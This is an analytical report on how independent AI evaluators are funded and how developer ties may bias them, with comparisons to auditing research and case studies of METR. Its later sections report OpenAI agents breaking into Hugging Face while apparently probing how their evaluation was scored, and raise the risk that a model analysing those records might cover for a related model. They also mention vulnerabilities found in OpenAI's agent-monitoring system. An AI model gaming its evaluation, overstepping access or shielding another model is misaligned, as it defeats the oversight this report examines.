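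Removing the incentive to please clients also does not give assessors a reason to be accurate. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings and that agencies inflate grades to win their business. But he argues that critics are wrong to expect that ending this practice alone would make ratings accurate. An assessor with a guaranteed income and no client to please might put too little effort into the work. In Gujarat, the solution was to recheck assessors' work and pay them for accuracy, which is much easier with pollution readings than with forecasts of rare disasters.

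### Designs for paying AI assessors

In an appendix on "auditee pays" models, Brundage and colleagues report that AI assessors are currently funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. Other possible sources they list are insurers, pools run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, and levies on the whole industry. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. But they found little evidence on how well any of the alternatives work, so they recommend research instead of endorsing a model.

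A levy would be the simplest to run. Suppose a law required every developer with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue to pay 0.1% of that revenue. A company at the threshold would pay $500,000, and one with revenue of $30 billion would pay $30 million. Brundage and colleagues note that even a small levy could expand the field substantially. But in this example, most of the money would come from two or three companies. If contributions were voluntary, one of them could punish the whole profession by leaving the fund. Setting the rate in law would prevent that, though the same companies could still lobby to lower it.

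Anthropic proposed several of these changes in its June 2026 framework. It suggested that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends financially on any one developer. It also wanted money for new organizations that hope to become evaluators, which would help with the shortage of experts. Under the basic requirement, a developer would still engage its own evaluator. To discourage developers from seeking out the most lenient one, government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, "particularly in high-stakes cases".

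Of the proposals leading developers have published in this debate, this one comes closest to the Gujarat system, and it is notable because Anthropic would lose some control under it. But Anthropic offered random assignment and pooled funding as options rather than firm requirements. Its proposed ratings would partly serve the same purpose as the repeat readings in Gujarat, although judging an evaluator's published argument is a weaker check than repeating its tests. The agency would also need to read the unredacted reports, because it might otherwise mark down a careful evaluator when the developer had removed the best evidence from the public version.

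Anthropic also described a possible backstop in which an agency could seek remedies if a developer's evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested, or had too little time or access to do the job properly. The remedies might include fines or a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem. Developers who still chose their own assessor would then have a reason to choose a credible one.

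Assignment by lot works best when candidates are roughly interchangeable. A group that specializes in biological weapons cannot easily replace one that studies deception by models, so each kind of risk would need its own lottery, and some lotteries might have only two entrants. A regulator could match assessors to developers more sensibly, but developers could lobby the regulator, and a regulator with a grudge against a developer could assign it the harshest assessor. Drawing lots among candidates that the regulator has found competent would limit both problems. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's affairs. Assessors of AI developers would need that time too, though a longer assignment also gives them more time to become friends with the developer's staff.

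The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators and protect their independence. Such a body could ensure that money went only to competent assessors. But every assessor would have to please it, so its own funding and appointments would matter a great deal.

Insurers have a different motive, because an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the resulting claims. Brundage and colleagues therefore consider insurers natural employers of auditors. Ship classification began in a similar way, with surveys for insurers, though shipowners later started paying for them. But an insurer cares only about losses it has agreed to cover. It might pay for a thorough audit of faulty software or data theft but exclude a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. Brundage and colleagues want governments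 to settle insurers' pending requests over which AI risks they may exclude. Until that happens, it is unclear how much auditing insurers would want to buy.

All these arrangements can fail if the developer finds another way to reward the assessor. In Gujarat the danger was a bribe, but an AI developer could instead offer a lawful consulting contract, a job, or free computing credits like those OpenAI gave METR. Even an assessor that a regulator had chosen at random and paid from a levy could be lenient with a developer that was about to hire its advisory team for $2 million. The third view therefore also requires limits on advisory work, at least between an assessor and the developers it might assess. Research raises the problem less often, because a group can fund it without the developer's money.

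### Public institutes that research and test

Governments can also pay for assessment by doing it themselves. Anthropic said that ideally a government agency would be able to test models and judge their overall risk, and that such an agency might eventually replace private evaluators. Britain and the United States already have public institutes that combine research with testing and don't need fees from developers.

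The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government. Brundage and colleagues say it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, which makes it considerably larger than METR or Apollo Research. They also single it out for publishing a relatively large, though still limited, amount about its methods and findings. It does research and tests models before and after release, but it does not certify them. No British law lets it demand access to a model or stop a release, so it depends on developers' consent, as private evaluators do.

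The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also works by agreement. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release and do related research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, said it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the Secretary of Commerce. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings and information sharing to encourage voluntary product improvements. The center therefore both tests developers' models and gives developers a form of advice, which they can decline to follow.

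Public funding does not remove an assessor's fear of losing access to models. A public institute whose reputation depends on testing the newest models has a lot to lose if a developer stops supplying them. Its one advantage over a private assessor is that the government can threaten to legislate.

Government assessors are subject to political direction, which private assessors mostly escape. This has been plain in the United States this year. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported in July that the center's head had resigned three months after his selection. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House. An administration might want a favourable verdict on an American company that competes with Chinese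 ones, or a harsh verdict on a company that has annoyed it. These reports contain no evidence that anyone changed a finding. But an outsider applying the accountants' test of appearance would have good reason for doubt, and could not check the work of an assessor that publishes nothing.

The center's partnerships can also bring in commercial ties. In October Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, published a benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. This is a mild concern because anyone can criticize a public benchmark, but it would be serious if such a partner also helped decide whether a model passed.

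A law could protect the center somewhat. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the center into statute and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Statutory duties are harder for a new secretary to cancel than a directive. How much independence the center gained would depend on who could appoint and dismiss its head, and on whether it had to publish its results. Obernolte's separate draft bill would have the same center license private assessors and write their conflict-of-interest rules. If Congress adopted that bill, the center's independence would matter even more, because political pressure on the center could then affect every licensed assessor in the country.

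The European Union has gone furthest in giving public experts legal backing. In June 2026, according to TNW, it appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel under Article 68 of its AI Act. The panel advises the European Commission's AI Office and helps develop methods for evaluating models. It can also send the Commission a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel cannot give developers orders, but the Commission can require information from them, evaluate their models, and appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation on its behalf.

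Under the AI Act, panel members must be independent of AI providers, publicly declare their interests, and take no instructions from anyone in their work for the panel. A developer that disliked an evaluation could not end it by refusing to renew a contract. But the Commission decides whether to follow up on an alert, and it has its own reasons to hesitate, such as trade disputes or fear of driving companies away. It is also too early to know how often the panel will issue alerts or how the Commission will respond.

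All these bodies have to recruit from the same small field. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced models. Developers want to hire many of them and can usually pay far more than a government. A tester at a public institute who hopes to work next year for the developer being tested has the same reason to be lenient as a private auditor with that hope. A long waiting period before such moves would reduce the temptation, but it would also deter some of the people a public institute most needs to hire.

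## Does advising a developer weaken later judgement of it?

The three positions differ most on advice, and the best test of them comes from accounting. Audit firms sold advice to their audit clients for decades, and since February 2001 American public companies have had to disclose how much they pay their auditors for audits and for advice. Researchers can therefore compare the audits of clients that bought a lot of advice with those of clients that bought little.

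### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, of which $27 million, or 52%, was for work other than the audit. The first fee disclosures in 2001 showed that the average company also paid its auditor about half the total for services other than the audit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*. The split in fees alone therefore cannot explain what went wrong at Enron.

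Andersen knew that Enron was a risky client. At a meeting in February 2001, Andersen's accountants discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, who was earning money from a partnership involved in the company's off-the-books deals. Fox News (2015) reported that Andersen judged the risks manageable and kept the client, estimating that fees could reach $100 million a year. That was nearly double what Enron had paid in 2000, and most of the increase would presumably have come from advice.

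Enron went bankrupt that December. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its work for Enron, and the firm gave up its licences. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but the damage to Andersen's reputation kept it from returning as a viable business, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*.

Andersen may have gone easy on Enron because it hoped to sell more advice, or because it had helped design some of what it was auditing. But it also stood to lose $25 million a year in audit fees, which would have given even a firm that sold no advice a reason to please Enron. In 2005 the accounting scholars DeFond and Francis wrote that there was "no evidence whatsoever" that non-audit work caused Andersen's problems at Enron. *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, a statistical analysis that pools earlier studies,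 quotes their view somewhat favourably.

### Section 201 and the SEC's principles

Congress restricted what auditors can sell to their clients before researchers had settled whether such work weakens an auditor's judgement. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars firms that audit American public companies from selling those clients eight types of service: bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal audit, management and personnel functions, investment services, and legal or expert services unrelated to the audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can add to the list. Auditors may still sell other services, including most tax advice, if the directors who oversee the audit approve in advance.

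The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, had already tightened its rules on auditors in 2000 with *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*. It put the Act's limits into effect in 2003 with *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*. The limits rest on three principles: an auditor should not audit its own work, act as management, or act as the client's advocate. A firm that values a company's assets and then audits the accounts is checking its own figures. A firm that makes decisions for the company becomes part of what it is supposed to examine, and one that argues the company's case in court has taken the company's side.

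Section 201 applies only to audit clients, so a firm can design one company's information systems and audit another's. It is therefore much milder than the ISO rule, which bans certifiers of management systems from offering consultancy.

### What the fee studies found

According to *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, the Act's drafters relied on research by three accounting professors, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson. In *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, they looked for signs that auditors had let managers adjust profits to please investors. They studied 3,074 non-financial companies that disclosed their fees between February and June 2001. Companies with high non-audit fees were less likely to fall just short of stock analysts' profit forecasts, and more likely to match them or beat them by one cent a share. Nelson told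 MIT Sloan Management Review that moving a typical company from the bottom quarter to the top quarter, ranked by the non-audit share of its fees, raised its chance of doing so by 8%.

Those companies also had larger discretionary accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash its operations bring in, and discretionary accruals are the part that a statistical model of the industry does not predict. A large figure can mean that managers recorded sales early or hid profits to use in a worse year. But a third sign of adjusted profits, a small rise in profit over the previous year, had no link to non-audit fees. Higher audit fees went with fewer signs of adjusted profits. Clients pay audit fees too, so this suggests that dependence on a client's money is not the whole problem.

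DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied going-concern opinions, the warnings auditors should issue when they seriously doubt that a company can stay in business. The auditor decides directly whether to issue one. Clients dread these warnings because they make it harder to raise money, so a compromised auditor should issue fewer of them. DeFond and colleagues found no significant link between the warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. They suggested that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they could gain by giving in to clients.

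Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared the fees paid to auditors between 1995 and 2000 by companies that had to restate (correct) their published accounts and by similar companies that did not. A news summary, *Study*, puts the two groups at 382 and 443 companies respectively. Companies that paid their auditor more for tax advice were less likely to restate. Fees for designing financial information systems or for internal audit had no significant link with restatements, but fees for unspecified services had some link.

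In Section 201, Congress banned two services for which Kinney and colleagues found no significant harm. The services may still have been harmful, since a study can easily miss an effect if few companies bought them.

Later research has not settled the matter. Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano (2023), in *The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality*, reviewed 124 studies from 1985 to 2022 and concluded that most found no significant effect on the actual quality of audits. Of the 19 studies they list on going-concern warnings, ten found no link with non-audit fees, four found fewer warnings where fees were higher, and five found that the result depended on the circumstances. Most British research linked higher non-audit fees to worse audits, but most research in the United States, Australia and New Zealand did not. Exceptions include Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange,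 who found that Australian auditors issued fewer warnings to distressed clients that paid them more for other services.

*Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* combined the earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.02 between higher non-audit fees and worse financial reporting. The fees would therefore account for about 0.04% (0.02 squared) of the variation in reporting quality. The paper attributes the low correlation to the mix of measures researchers used.

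Selective publication could have distorted this research in either direction. Quick and colleagues note that journals prefer significant results, so there may be unpublished studies that found no effect. But the accounting establishment had disliked the work of Frankel and colleagues, and Francis suspected in 2004 that some academics were sympathetic to publishing rebuttals that leading journals would normally reject.

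A small average effect also does not rule out occasional disasters. If advice ruined one audit in 1,000 and did not affect the rest, most of these studies would find no effect, even though that one failure could be as serious as Enron's.

### Why the type of service matters

Tax advice has the best record, probably because it overlaps with the audit. An auditor has to examine a client's tax accounts anyway, and someone who has worked on them knows where the difficult estimates are. A failing company may also need help with tax planning, and the auditor can learn from that work how serious the company's problems are. *Determinants and consequences of auditor‐provided tax services*, a review of the international literature, found that American studies support this benefit but that results elsewhere are mixed. Repeated work may be safer than a single large project, since the auditor keeps learning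 from it.

Actuarial work for insurers has a worse record. An insurer must estimate how much money to set aside for future claims, and an auditor that helped with the estimate must then judge whether it is reasonable. Quick and colleagues list a 2014 American study that linked actuarial services from auditors to poorer estimates of these reserves. It is one of the few studies that test self-review fairly directly, because the auditor advises on a figure and later judges the same figure.

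Two American studies from 2021 and 2022 linked even tax advice from auditors to poorer tax estimates, although others found that it improved tax reserves or reduced tax-related corrections. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that giving advice can help an auditor understand a client as a whole while making the auditor less critical of the specific matters it advised on.

### Why bias is hard to measure

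Researchers cannot observe whether an auditor was biased, so each study uses a proxy. Discretionary accruals are a weak one. None of the several models for estimating them is clearly better than the others, and a company with long contracts can appear to be manipulating its profits when it is only making difficult estimates. Managers may also use accruals honestly, to tell investors something they know about future sales. Profits that just reach a forecast are also ambiguous, because a company can reach the forecast by selling more.

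Restatements are better evidence because they show that an auditor approved accounts containing a serious error. But they are rare, they reveal only errors that someone later found, and they do not show whether the auditor was biased or merely missed something. A missing going-concern warning is a failure only if the company deserved one. Advice may have rescued the company, in which case the auditor was right not to give a warning.

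Treating a finding of "no effect" as reassurance is risky. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that studies found no link because their measures were too weak to detect one. Companies also choose how much advice to buy, and one that is growing fast or reorganizing may need more advice and have messier accounts, whoever audits it.

### Does advice make an audit better?

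Quick and colleagues describe a 2015 study of American companies that bought tax services from their auditors. These companies were less likely to report serious weaknesses in their internal controls, which the researchers traced to companies improving their controls in time rather than to lenient auditors. Another study linked internal audit work by the outside auditor to a lower risk of misleading accounts, although Section 201 forbids that combination.

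Knowledge gained from advising a client can also make an auditor more dependent on that client. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million for an annual audit that costs it $900,000 to carry out. If advising the client teaches it enough to cut that cost to $800,000, the audit may improve, but the auditor's annual profit doubles, so it loses twice as much if the client dismisses it. Studies of fees measure only the net effect, so a finding of no effect could mean that advice has little influence or that a large benefit and a large harm cancel out.

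To partly separate the effect of knowing a client better from a loss of independence, researchers have looked at advice the client bought later. An auditor can't have learned from work it has not yet done, so a link between next year's advisory fees and leniency this year points to a loss of independence. According to Quick and colleagues, a 2014 study found that later fees were linked to adjusted profits before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act but not afterwards, and found no effect on going-concern opinions or restatements. If the link to adjusted profits is real, a rule against assessors judging their own past advice misses part of the problem, because an assessor may also hope to sell advice after a favourable verdict.

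The change after 2002 has at least two possible causes. The Act may have removed the most dangerous services, or Andersen's collapse may have frightened auditors into taking more care. In either case, studies of audits since then cover firms that work under a ban, so they are poor evidence that AI assessors could do without one.

Research on how outsiders perceive audits is less divided. Most studies that Quick and colleagues reviewed found that investors, lenders or other users had less confidence in an audit when the auditor earned high fees for non-audit services. The effect varied by service and by reader, and people with less accounting knowledge tended to worry more. Quick and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not justify banning non-audit services to improve the actual quality of audits, but that bans could improve confidence in them. They favoured a list of prohibited services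 and considered it unnecessarily strict to require audit-only firms.

Auditors are paid partly to give readers confidence in a company's financial statements, so readers' belief that advising weakens audits is a substantial reason to ban it. The SEC still cites a 1984 Supreme Court opinion that says of financial statements, "the public must also perceive them as being accurate". But if most readers are wrong about the harm, a ban gives up useful knowledge because of a mistaken belief.

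### What carries over to AI

Like auditors, assessors who advise AI developers would probably be tempted to defend their own advice and would hope for future work. Advising might help them more than it helps auditors, because it can teach them how well a new test works as well as how the client operates. But AI lacks several of the conditions that may have kept auditors honest.

DeFond and colleagues credited the threat of lawsuits and lost reputation with deterring lenient audits. Few people can sue an AI evaluator over a mistaken report, and a small nonprofit could not pay much if they won. Such a group values its reputation, but fear of losing it deters leniency only if mistakes come to light. Restatements and bankruptcies can expose an auditor's mistakes. But if an evaluator says a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and the real figure is 1 in 100, the evaluator will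 usually appear to have been right, because the catastrophe probably won't happen.

These penalties also do little to reduce unconscious bias. Economic theories of auditing assume that auditors knowingly lower the quality of their work to earn more, but psychologists have argued that ordinary mental shortcuts bias auditors without their noticing.

Accountants also judge a company against detailed rules that they did not write for that client, and a large firm has thousands of clients, so losing one does it little harm. AI assessors have much vaguer criteria and only a handful of leading developers to assess. Nobody could repeat the work of Frankel and colleagues on so few companies, so evidence about AI will have to come from individual cases.

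Most of the accounting studies measure fees, and METR takes no payment from AI companies. The studies are therefore weak evidence of whether advising a developer would affect METR's later judgement of it. Any such effect would have to come from pride, friendship or the wish to keep its access to the companies.

### METR's recommendations on gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers retrained it as a malicious user might, to see whether it could reach the level of biological, chemical or cyber ability that the company's safety policy calls "High". They asked METR and other outsiders to review their method. METR (2025) could recommend only changes that related to catastrophic risk and that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. Its review did not cover whether OpenAI should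 release the model.

METR made 17 recommendations and considered six of them urgent. One was to check the reliability of ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in biology procedures. An earlier version had overstated models' performance, and OpenAI reran all its models on a corrected one. METR also suggested retraining gpt-oss on material more like that test, and OpenAI added biology procedures with errors deliberately inserted by another of its models. OpenAI said it had adopted nine recommendations, but METR's table lists eight. The difference is probably METR's urgent request for clear criteria for calling a model "High", which METR classed as only partly addressed. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them.

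Suppose an insurer later asked METR whether OpenAI had been right to conclude that gpt-oss was below the "High" level. METR would have to judge retraining that OpenAI had changed at METR's suggestion. If another laboratory then used better training material to elicit dangerous biological knowledge from the model, METR would have to admit that its advice had fallen short. It would face a self-review threat even though it had not been paid. METR would have no such reason to excuse the missing thresholds, since it had asked for them and publicly criticized their absence. It might instead be too harsh on a developer that had turned down its advice.

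METR soon assessed OpenAI again, this time evaluating whether the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could dangerously automate AI research or copy itself and operate beyond human control. It judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. METR's recent advice to OpenAI on gpt-oss had concerned biological, chemical and cyber misuse, so METR was not reviewing its own advice. A ban on all later assessment would have prevented this evaluation, while a ban limited to the subject of the advice would have allowed it and would fit the accounting evidence better.

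Outsiders can apply such a limit only if they know what the advice changed. OpenAI helped by including an appendix in the gpt-oss model card that lists which recommendations it adopted and which it rejected. But METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and it removed a reference to differences between the final paper and an earlier draft because OpenAI considered the draft confidential. METR says the removal did not alter its conclusions. Still, an outsider would need to compare the two versions to work out how much of the method came from METR.

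### METR and developers' safety policies

METR's influence on safety policies is harder to confine to one subject. In September 2023, while still called ARC Evals, it published the basic components of "responsible scaling policies", which tie a developer's safeguards to its models' abilities, and explained why it found them promising. By February 2025, METR had listed published safety policies from eight companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

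METR would be reviewing more or less of its own work depending on what it assesses. If it checks whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its policy, METR is judging the developer's conduct. If it judges whether the policy is strict enough, it may be judging clauses it inspired or helped to draft. It has the most at stake if it assesses whether ability thresholds are a sound way to control AI at all, because a negative finding would count against one of its best-known ideas.

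METR's published criticism does not fully test this. It has said that OpenAI failed to explain its thresholds and that Anthropic may already have crossed one. Someone who strongly believed in thresholds could easily make both criticisms, because they concern how a developer applied the approach. An article from January 2025 is better evidence. In it, METR argued that testing models before public release is not an adequate framework for managing risk. METR is well known for that kind of testing, so it can evidently criticize a practice it helped to establish.

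Under the ISO rules, writing one developer's policy would count as consultancy, but publishing a general proposal probably would not. If a law treated every policy based on METR's proposal as METR's own work, it would bar METR from assessing nearly all the leading developers. A narrower rule could bar METR from judging provisions it had drafted for a particular developer, and have someone else judge whether such policies work.

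### Assessors that write their own standards

An assessor that writes the standard it later applies can have a similar stake, even if it advises no one. METR's *Careers* page says that METR contributed to STREAM, a standard for evaluation methods. METR could also have to meet AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators that its staff helped write.

Whoever writes a standard knows what each requirement is for, and can tell when a developer has met its wording but defeated its purpose. But they may be slow to see what the standard leaves out. If a standard for biological risks tests only whether a model can answer questions, they may certify a model that answers badly but can guide someone through laboratory work by spotting their mistakes on video.

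An assessor could also have commercial reasons to write a standard that favours its own tools, or one that is easy to pass, to attract developers. California makes this possible by asking applicants to propose the benchmarks and methods they will use as IVOs. The Government Operations Agency can reject a poor method, but it will need experts to recognize one, and some of them may work for other applicants.

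American accountants faced a version of this conflict while their professional body wrote the standards for auditing public companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave that power to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which still uses accountants' expertise but does not give audit firms the final say. AI evaluators could likewise draft standards for a public body to approve and revise. Until such a body exists, an assessor that applies its own standard could at least disclose this in its report and describe any serious danger it found that the standard does not cover.

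## How far today's AI evaluators depend on developers

Researchers could use fees to study auditors' independence because clients paid their auditors and had to publish the amounts. Fees reveal less about the independence of AI evaluators. Some evaluators charge developers, while others refuse developers' money but accept free use of the developers' models. Almost all need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and the developer often has a say in what they publish. Individual evaluators may also have friends at the company, hope to work there, or own its shares.

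### METR's donors

METR's public disclosures show how many of these ties can remain in an organization that takes no fees from AI developers. METR says on its website that it runs on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and funds that pool many people's gifts. The UK AI Security Institute is also a donor. The European AI Office pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI, and METR says this contract provides a small part of its income.

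METR also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies (those that build the most advanced models) or at their direction. Without this rule, a few employees who had grown rich from their shares could give METR more than it would ever accept from their employer. The rule also excludes likely donors, since some people who build advanced AI worry about its risks. By contrast, AVERI, the auditing organization that Miles Brundage heads, disclosed gifts from current and former employees of frontier companies, though not from executives, when it launched in January 2026. These gifts matter less while AVERI works on how audits should be done than they would if it began judging those companies itself.

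In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. It plans to spend the money on work including studying what AI agents can do on their own, tracking how far AI is speeding up its own development, assessing companies and investigating incidents. Donors may pay the commitments over several years, so the total is not METR's annual income. Still, METR could survive a quarrel with any one developer. The quarrel might later hurt its fundraising, because much of the work it has promised donors requires developers' cooperation.

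Some of the money may also be distantly connected to a developer. Gyges points out that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that Coefficient Giving funded the programme. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, is itself funded mainly by investors in Anthropic. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it also funded the research group that METR split from in 2023. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the RAND money would reach METR, but admits having no proof.

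If the RAND grant is part of the $71 million, it makes up about 14% of the total. That share is substantial, but the connection is weak evidence of bias because the investors gave the money away and it passed through two other organizations before it reached METR. Nothing suggests that anyone asked METR for leniency. An outsider might still want to know about the connection before relying on METR's verdict on Anthropic, and a statement that METR takes no money from AI companies would not reveal it.

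### Free computing credits

METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the fragments of text by which developers measure and bill model use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

Gyges argues that METR cannot call itself financially independent while it takes tokens worth millions of dollars from AI developers, since tokens are the main product they sell. This is partly right. Suppose a developer gives METR credits with a list price of $2 million, and METR would have bought $500,000 worth if it had to pay. The gift saves METR $500,000 and lets it run experiments it would otherwise have skipped. METR cannot spend the credits on salaries, so they are worth less to it than $2 million in cash, but it would certainly notice their loss.

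What an evaluator uses free credits for also matters. An evaluator that uses them to test the donor's own model gains little, because it could not do the test any other way. Credits that METR's engineers use to write software reduce METR's ordinary running costs. METR's website lists all of these uses in one sentence and gives no amounts. Readers could judge METR's dependence much better if it published the value of each developer's credits every year and how much of that was used to test the developer's models.

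### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

An evaluator can pay to replace the credits a developer gives it, but access to an unreleased model is harder to replace because only the developer can grant it. Some evaluators can avoid this problem by studying open-weight models, as Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for inspecting AI systems, has done in part of its research. But an evaluator that wants to know what the leading companies are running internally has to ask them.

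METR did this for its Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it published in May 2026 after an assessment that ran from February 16 to March 16. METR describes the terms as follows:

- Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. This covered the models' abilities, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly its AI was progressing.
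- METR wrote a private report for each company.
- Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could have information about itself removed or made anonymous.
- METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.
- A company could leave silently, for any reason, at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information.

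The terms gave METR more than it had received before. Some earlier agreements required it to submit its evaluation reports to the company for review and approval. METR also told its donors that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it put limits on the risk without the caveats previous projects had needed.

METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. The biggest weakness is probably that companies could leave silently. If a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR was finding, and withdrawn, readers would see the same report on the same four companies and have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. There may have been no fifth company, but a report on companies that chose to stay cannot support conclusions about the whole industry. The right to leave could also have influenced METR even if no company used it, because METR's staff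 knew throughout that a company could respond to unwelcome findings by taking its information out of the report.

METR marked a redaction in its report only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. It says that companies also removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not mark these removals. The report's opening statement that no other important information is missing therefore does not rule out a fair number of unmarked cuts.

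METR says with unusual directness that it agreed to these terms because its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". It says this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. For example, it offered the silent exit, objected to relatively few redactions, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on abilities or safety. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment.

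Any careful assessor would drop a claim it couldn't defend, but METR may have demanded stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, perhaps without noticing. Leaving out comparisons does more certain harm, because customers, insurers and legislators would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring, and a company that came last would have a strong reason to improve.

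METR stands by its conclusions and thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what the assessor and the public get to see. Publishing these compromises is evidence of METR's good faith, since a company could hardly have forced it to. The disclosure is also the best available evidence that an assessor's dependence on access can shape its choices even when it receives no fee. METR could reasonably reply that stricter terms might have produced no report at all, which is a good reason to have run the pilot but not to call the result an audit.

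### Investigating OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. No law gave an outside body the power to enter OpenAI's offices and examine its records, so an independent investigation required OpenAI's consent.

OpenAI let three investigators work on its premises over a total of six days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their investigation covered events from June 26 to July 13. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were METR employees. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, worked under contract to METR.

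Six days is short for this kind of work. In July, METR had published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The Decoder reported that METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. A full investigation would examine whether a particular training run had taught the agents to misbehave, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The August investigation was the narrower kind and, judging by its title, covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

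The investigators used AI to analyse the evidence. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported that they used an estimated $400,000 in OpenAI credits and warned that this could weaken the investigation. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and the model they used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack, according to TNW.

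The gift and the choice of model raise different problems. The gift was small for METR, about 0.6% of the $71 million it had just raised. METR could have paid the bill itself, which would have looked better and cost it little.

Paying would not have made the analysis more reliable. Two models from one family have probably had similar training, so the model reading the records might overlook the same things as the model that produced them, or accept a bad excuse. At worst, it might deliberately protect the other model. The investigators needed AI because there was more material than they could read, so they could check only a sample of its work by hand. A competitor's model would have been a better choice, but OpenAI would probably have refused to send confidential records to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that problem, though it might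 have been less capable.

Wijk and colleagues published their report on August 26 and concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how their evaluation was scored. They also said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. Readers were therefore told about redactions but had to trust the team on which ones were important.

Cotra later wrote that the team had tried to publish as much evidence as possible, and that a careful reader's interpretation of it would be about as good as Cotra's own. The report has an appendix on methods but omits the investigators' prompts and code. The prompts would help outsiders because they contain the instructions the analysing model followed. If those instructions defined deception narrowly, for instance, the model would have found less of it.

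METR kept working with OpenAI after the investigation. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. This is mildly reassuring, since OpenAI evidently did not punish METR for investigating an embarrassing incident. It also shows why an evaluator might be careful around a developer, because METR had more than a fee at stake. OpenAI could have refused the access METR needed for the test.

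### Control over publication

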